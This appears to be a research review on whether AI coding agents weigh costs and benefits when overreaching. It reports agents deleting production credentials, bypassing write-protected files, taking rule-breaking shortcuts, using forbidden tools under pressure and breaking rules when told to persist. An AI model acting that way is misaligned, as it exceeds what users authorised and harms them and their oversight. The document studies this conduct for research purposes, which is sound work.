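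The tool made stopping more acceptable without making further calls more expensive. An agent that weighs its options could respond to this, since handing over a problem may be worth more than leaving it unfinished, but an agent following instructions would also respond.

Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool. In a separate experiment on 102 other tasks, software watched the model's run for the relevant evidence, then reminded the model to review what work was still possible. The model handed over the problem in 42.5% of blocked runs with these reminders and 16.3% without them. It solved about the same share of tasks with no fault either way. The reminders drew on evidence already in the run, so the model had been failing to use what it had seen, though it may also have read the reminders as a hint to stop.

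### Separating uncertainty from indifference to cost

An agent can have good reason to keep working on a fix that is already correct, because it can't see the hidden tests. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the fix failed those tests in about 30% of the runs where the agent's own tests had passed. In SWE-agent, later work repaired 24 fixes and broke 3. In mini-SWE-agent, it repaired far fewer, and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it broke more fixes than it repaired. Stopping that model when its own tests first passed therefore resolved 1.7 percentage points more issues, and it also cut the cost by 19.0%.

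The fresh copy of Qwen3.6-27B was also cautious, asking for more work on 160 of the 272 fixes that were already correct. It had no run in progress to continue, which suggests that much of the caution was real uncertainty. But it approved the other 41%, while the working agent hardly ever agreed to stop. Uncertainty may therefore explain only part of the extra work, although the two saw different information.

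None of these agents was charged for commands, so a small doubt could justify many more of them. An experimenter could separate doubt from indifference to cost by varying both the charge per command and how far the agent can trust its tests. In SWE-agent, a test passed in about 350 runs, and the work after that produced a net gain of 21 correct fixes. If a correct fix is worth 100 points, that work gained about 6 points per run. It took roughly 48 commands per run, so on average it was worth doing only if each command cost less than about 0.13 points.

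Suppose the experimenter deducts either 0.02 or 0.5 points per command. An agent that is unsure of its fix, weighs the deduction and has a realistic idea of what more work achieves should continue at the lower rate and do much less at the higher one. An agent indifferent to the deduction would do the same amount at both. A third rate of 3 points, at which 48 commands would lose more points than a correct fix earns, should deter even an agent that weighs the deduction but greatly overestimates how often later work repairs a fix. In another condition, the agent would learn that its own tests are exactly the ones that determine its score. Once those tests passed, neither agent would have a reason to continue, but an agent acting from habit might.

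More information doesn't always help agents stop. In *Done, But Not Sure*, agents completed more simulated physical tasks when they received feedback on whether each action had worked. But only models whose reports already tracked the state of the task became better at reporting that they were done. The feedback covered only single actions, so it may not have shown the other models that the whole task was done.

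## Costs and actions outside the assigned task

Experimenters have mostly charged agents for harmless actions, such as searches and test runs. A charge that reduces these actions might not reduce overreach, because overreach often takes few calls. Claude Code, for example, deleted the production credentials with one command. Opening each file first to check its contents would have taken several more calls, so a charge per call would have made the careful approach cost more than the reckless one.

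Whether an action is overreach also depends on what the user has authorised, but authorisation hardly matters for an unnecessary search. An agent might leave a file alone because a rule forbids deleting it, without considering what the deletion would cost or achieve.

### How wording and software affect overreach

Qu and colleagues built a benchmark of 500 scenarios, each with an ordinary request and at least one opportunity to go beyond it. They collected about 7,500 runs from four coding agents and six models.

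A separate set of 76 hand-picked scenarios tested the effect of wording. Each had two versions, identical except that one included a statement of what the user had authorised. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 overreached in 0.0% of scenarios with the statement and 17.1% without it. With Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 3.9% with it and 15.8% without it.

The effect is probably much smaller in general. When Qu and colleagues also varied four other features of the scenarios, such as the number of distracting files, removing the statement raised GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points.

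The software around the model made a larger difference. On the 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. Across the models run in both programs, OpenHands completed slightly more tasks, so most of the overreach seems to have been unnecessary for completing them.

None of this shows whether agents weigh the pros and cons of acting outside the assigned task, because Qu and colleagues varied wording and software but never cost. A statement of scope would restrain an agent whether it treats rule-breaking as a reason against an action or simply follows instructions.

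The situation can matter even more than the wording. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions and had a second model continue each one by playing the user and setting up an opportunity for the agent to overreach. Across three situations and three recent models, the agents took the opportunity in 1% to 94% of runs. In one situation, the agent needed to edit a write-protected file. When the project's instructions prohibited bypassing the protection, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so, but Kimi K3 continued.

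### What happens when a shortcut stops being useful

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut around it, and varied the benefit of taking the shortcut. Every model attempted eight versions of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. The rules permitted the shortcut in two of the eight versions. The reported differences imply that 18 of the 86 cases were permitted, which leaves 68 rule-breaking cases in 1,260 runs (5.4%).

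| Change to the task | Shortcut rate before | Shortcut rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Make the rule vague | 1.9% | 6.7% |
| Stress that success is critical | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Permit the shortcut | 1.9% | 8.1% |
| Make the permitted shortcut useless | 8.1% | 0.5% |
| Block the official procedure | 1.9% | 17.6% |

The models took the permitted shortcut in 17 of 210 runs when it was useful and in 1 of 210 when it was useless, a drop of 7.6 percentage points. An agent acting from a fixed habit would have kept taking it, so this is fairly good evidence that the models took the shortcut because it helped. But the user had allowed the shortcut in both versions, so the comparison does not directly measure overreach.

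Blocking the official procedure raised the rate of shortcut use by 15.7 percentage points, from 4 runs in 210 to 37. The shortcut was then the only way to finish the task, so using it was unauthorised but not strictly extra. Agents seem to have used shortcuts mainly as a fallback. A review of the logs confirmed 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official procedure first.

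In a small follow-up on three of the tasks, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Also giving them an accepted way to report the problem reduced the number to four, but so did simply reminding them of the policy. The models could have weighed the shortcut against a better alternative, or they may just have been responding to a hint.

### Why responding to benefit differs from responding to cost

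An agent that weighs its options compares the shortcut with the official procedure. Its net gain from the shortcut is

$$W = (p_s - p_o)\,v + (c_o - c_s) - d$$

where $p_s$ and $p_o$ are the chances of finishing by the shortcut and by the official procedure, $v$ is the value of finishing, and $c_s$ and $c_o$ are what the two routes cost. The last term, $d$, is how much the agent counts against breaking a rule. It takes the shortcut only if $W$ is positive.

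Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues changed the first term. Making the shortcut useless removes its contribution to success, and blocking the official procedure reduces $p_o$ to zero. Raising the shortcut's cost would change $c_s$ instead.

As with searches, an agent can respond to a change in cost but not to a change in benefit, or the reverse. If it weighs benefit against cost, adding 10 points to the cost should have the same effect as removing 10 points of benefit.

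The equation also helps explain why stressing the importance of the task had no effect. Stressing importance raises $v$, but agents finished by the official procedure in 95.7% of the runs where it was open. The shortcut could hardly improve their chances, so an agent that weighs extra actions would have had little reason to take it, however much success mattered. With only four cases on each side, the comparison could also easily have missed a doubling in the rate of shortcut use. A better test would raise the stakes while the official procedure is blocked.

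*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) combined urgency with safety rules that hindered the task. GPT-4o satisfied 71.1% of its safety constraints under low pressure and 54.5% under high pressure, while its success rate rose from 60.9% to 69.0%. In one example, an agent that had to reach Tokyo by 9 a.m. found that no train would arrive in time and decided to book a flight, which its rules prohibited. Without the urgent wording, an agent facing the same obstacle refused. The equation predicts this behavior from a weigher when $v$ rises and $p_o$ is zero, but an agent that read the urgency as permission would have behaved the same way.

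### How scarcity can encourage overreach

A higher penalty per call can make an agent overreach more if the penalty also applies to the authorised route. Suppose the official procedure takes 12 calls and the shortcut takes two, both are certain to work, and the agent counts breaking the rule as a loss of 5 points. At 0.1 points per call, the shortcut saves 1 point, so the agent follows the procedure. If the penalty rises to 1 point per call, the shortcut saves 10 points and the agent takes it.

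The same price rise would stop the agent from making a search worth half a point. An experimenter who counted only searches would conclude that the higher price had increased restraint, even though the agent had also started breaking a rule.

A hard limit can create an even stronger motive. If the agent can complete the official procedure with 20 calls but not with 10, a limit of 10 has the same effect as blocking the procedure. It would also make a larger allowance valuable. An agent two calls short could gain the whole value of the task by using another team's quota, while an agent with calls to spare would gain nothing from it.

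A tight budget can also lead an agent to skip checks that would have stopped it from exceeding its permissions. Reading a policy document uses up a call and often reveals nothing relevant. An agent that reads less to save calls may break a rule it hasn't seen or delete a file without opening it.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes another way that scarcity can encourage recklessness. In the paper, an agent's budget rises and falls with its rewards, and its run ends when the budget reaches zero. The agent therefore cannot lose more than its remaining budget, but the person it works for might lose more.

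In their example, the budget is a user's remaining patience, which stands at 10 points with one answer left. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20, for an expected gain of 7. A very detailed answer has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, for an expected gain of 4.5. The moderate answer is better for the user. But the agent can lose at most 10 points, so its expected gain is 8 from the moderate answer and 9 from the detailed one, and it chooses the detailed one.

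If many rounds remained, an agent that ran out of budget would also lose later rewards, so it would have a reason to be cautious. A small budget can therefore make an agent either reckless or timid, depending on how much it could still earn. This result applies to ideal reward-maximisers, and language models may behave differently.

### Pressure and persistence

Two large experiments did not isolate cost, so they do not establish that scarcity causes overreach. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models a safe tool and a harmful one that they were instructed not to use. Either tool could supposedly complete the task, but the experimenters made the safe one fail every time. The models used the harmful tool in 18.6% of scenarios on average without added pressure, and in 46.9% after up to 12 increasingly forceful messages.

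One of the six kinds of pressure was "resource deprivation", which included rising tool costs and a dwindling number of calls. The messages also described shrinking memory, unreliable data and other problems, and came from increasingly senior people. Any effect of the tool costs is therefore mixed with the effects of these other changes.

The scoring makes even the overall effect of pressure hard to estimate. An agent counted as having used the forbidden tool if it did so in any round, so agents under pressure had up to 12 more opportunities. If 18.6% of agents used it in the first round and the rest had a constant 3.5% chance in each later round, the total would also reach 46.9%, without any increase in pressure. The pressure messages probably had some effect, since in some models over 90% of the forbidden calls came immediately after a message. But a plain request to try again might have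 had the same effect.

These models also seem to have relied heavily on wording. Giving the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name raised the average rate from 46.9% to 64.2%, even though the instructions still explained the tool's consequences. The name would not have affected an agent that carefully weighed those consequences.

In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied persistence instead. They placed 12 open models in simulated organisations and gave them tasks that the models could complete only by breaking a rule. In the persistence condition, they told the agent in the prompt not to stop until the work was finished, and the software sent it back up to six times if it stopped early.

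Persistence raised the violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user stated it. The instruction to continue seems to have been responsible, because messages that only restarted the agent made no significant difference in 23 of 24 comparisons. On tasks where a model broke the rule only with persistence, half of the violations came before any reminder.

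The median number of tool calls per run also rose, from 22 to 41. Ordinary work and rule-breaking increased together, which gives some reason to expect that an agent told to do less would also overreach less. But the actions had no price, and the reminders forced some of the additional calls. An agent that acts less because it treats a price as a request for restraint might also break fewer rules. An agent that weighs the price might break more rules if doing so saves calls.

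Agents also break rules without pressure or instructions to persist. In the simulated economies of *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), eight models broke rules in 10.1% to 29.5% of cases when neither the user nor any other character had asked them to. The paper attributes this to the incentives in the task, but the rates alone don't rule out habit or a misunderstanding of the rules.

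### From fewer actions to means and ends

The experiments with priced searches may not show that agents take extra actions as means to their goals. The argument for that conclusion is that extra actions become rarer as they become more expensive, so the agent must be weighing them and therefore takes them as means to its goal.

The first claim is true only of some agents in some tasks. Models responded to the size of a cost in the box game and when choosing travel routes, where the prompt supplied the relevant numbers, and this is enough to support the claim in those settings. But without reasoning, Qwen3-8B retrieved documents at nearly every cost level, and hard limits can reduce the number of actions by ending runs early. None of these experiments tested the claim for overreach, and scarcity could even reverse the effect.

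A drop in the number of extra actions is weaker evidence that the agent weighs their costs and benefits. An agent may act less because it takes the price as a hint, or because training taught it to slow down when numbers are large. Researchers can test for this by checking whether the agent drops the least useful actions first and stops taking an action when it can no longer help. Agents in *Instrumental Choices* passed the second check, since they almost never took shortcuts that were useless. But those shortcuts had no stated price, so the best evidence that agents respond to benefit and the best evidence that they respond to price come from different models doing different tasks.

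An agent may weigh an action's cost and still value the action for its own sake. Someone who buys fewer cakes when the price rises is weighing cost against pleasure, without using cakes as a means to anything else. Similarly, training might leave a coding agent with a preference for tidy code. It would refactor when that used little of its budget and stop when it used a lot, whether or not refactoring helped with the task.

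Making the action useless would expose such an agent, because it would go on refactoring. The models in *Instrumental Choices* mostly stopped taking the shortcut once it was no longer useful, which suggests that they had been using it to complete the task. In 78 of the 83 confirmed cases, the agent also connected the shortcut to the task in its text. This is weaker evidence, because an agent can give a plausible reason for something it did out of habit.

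Even if every step held, the argument would be about means to goals that users had assigned. The convergence thesis is about agents with many different final goals, so Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that the behaviour they observed does not by itself confirm the thesis.

### The missing experiment

The direct test would independently vary the cost of an out-of-scope action, its usefulness and whether the user has authorised it. In a sealed test environment, the action might cost 1 or 20 points. It would either help to complete the task or make no difference, and the user would either permit it or not mention it. Combining these options gives eight conditions.

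The predictions below assume that the higher price exceeds the action's benefit and that the agent knows when the action is useless.

| Agent | Price rises | Action becomes useless | User no longer permits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs benefit and price, ignores authorisation | Acts less | Stops | No change |
| Weighs benefit, price and authorisation | Acts less | Stops | Acts less |
| Fixed habit | No change | Continues | No change |
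| Acts less at any mention of a price | No change | May continue | Depends on the wording |
| Values the action for its own sake | Acts less | Continues | Depends on how much it values authorisation |

The price of the official procedure should stay fixed while the price of the out-of-scope action changes. A further condition could raise only the price of the official procedure. If scarcity encourages overreach, agents should take the out-of-scope action more often in that condition, even though its price has not changed.

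An agent could also take a price as permission to break the rule for a fee. The experimenter could reduce this problem by listing prices for every available action, including irrelevant ones, and stating separately that a price does not imply authorisation. That statement might itself reduce overreach, so it would have to appear in every condition.

An explicit prohibition would be a useful ninth condition, but it would be poorly suited to measuring the effect of price. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 never overreached in the 76 scenarios when the prompt stated what the user had authorised, so adding a price could not have lowered the rate.

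Overreach is rare enough that the experiment would need many runs. To detect a fall from rate $p_1$ to rate $p_2$ with 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent runs. Detecting a halving takes about 900 runs per condition if the starting rate is 5%, roughly the overall rate in *Instrumental Choices*. If the starting rate is 17.1%, as in Claude Code without the statement of scope, it takes about 240. Eight conditions would need about 7,200 runs in the first case, slightly fewer than Qu and colleagues collected, and about 1,900 in the second.

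Planning for the higher rate would be risky, because rates on the hand-picked scenarios varied between sets of runs. With a third model, MiniMax-M2.7, Claude Code overreached in 21.1% of those scenarios in one set and 6.6% in another. Lim and Neo also found that the starting rate varies greatly from one situation to another, so a pilot could identify situations where it is suitable.

Testing whether price matters more when the action is useful would take roughly twice as many runs per condition to detect a difference of the same size. Repeated runs of the same scenario are also correlated, which increases the number of runs needed. If each scenario ran ten times per condition and the correlation between its runs was 0.3, estimating a single rate would take 3.7 times as many runs as the formula for independent runs gives. Using the same scenarios in every condition would offset some of that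 increase.
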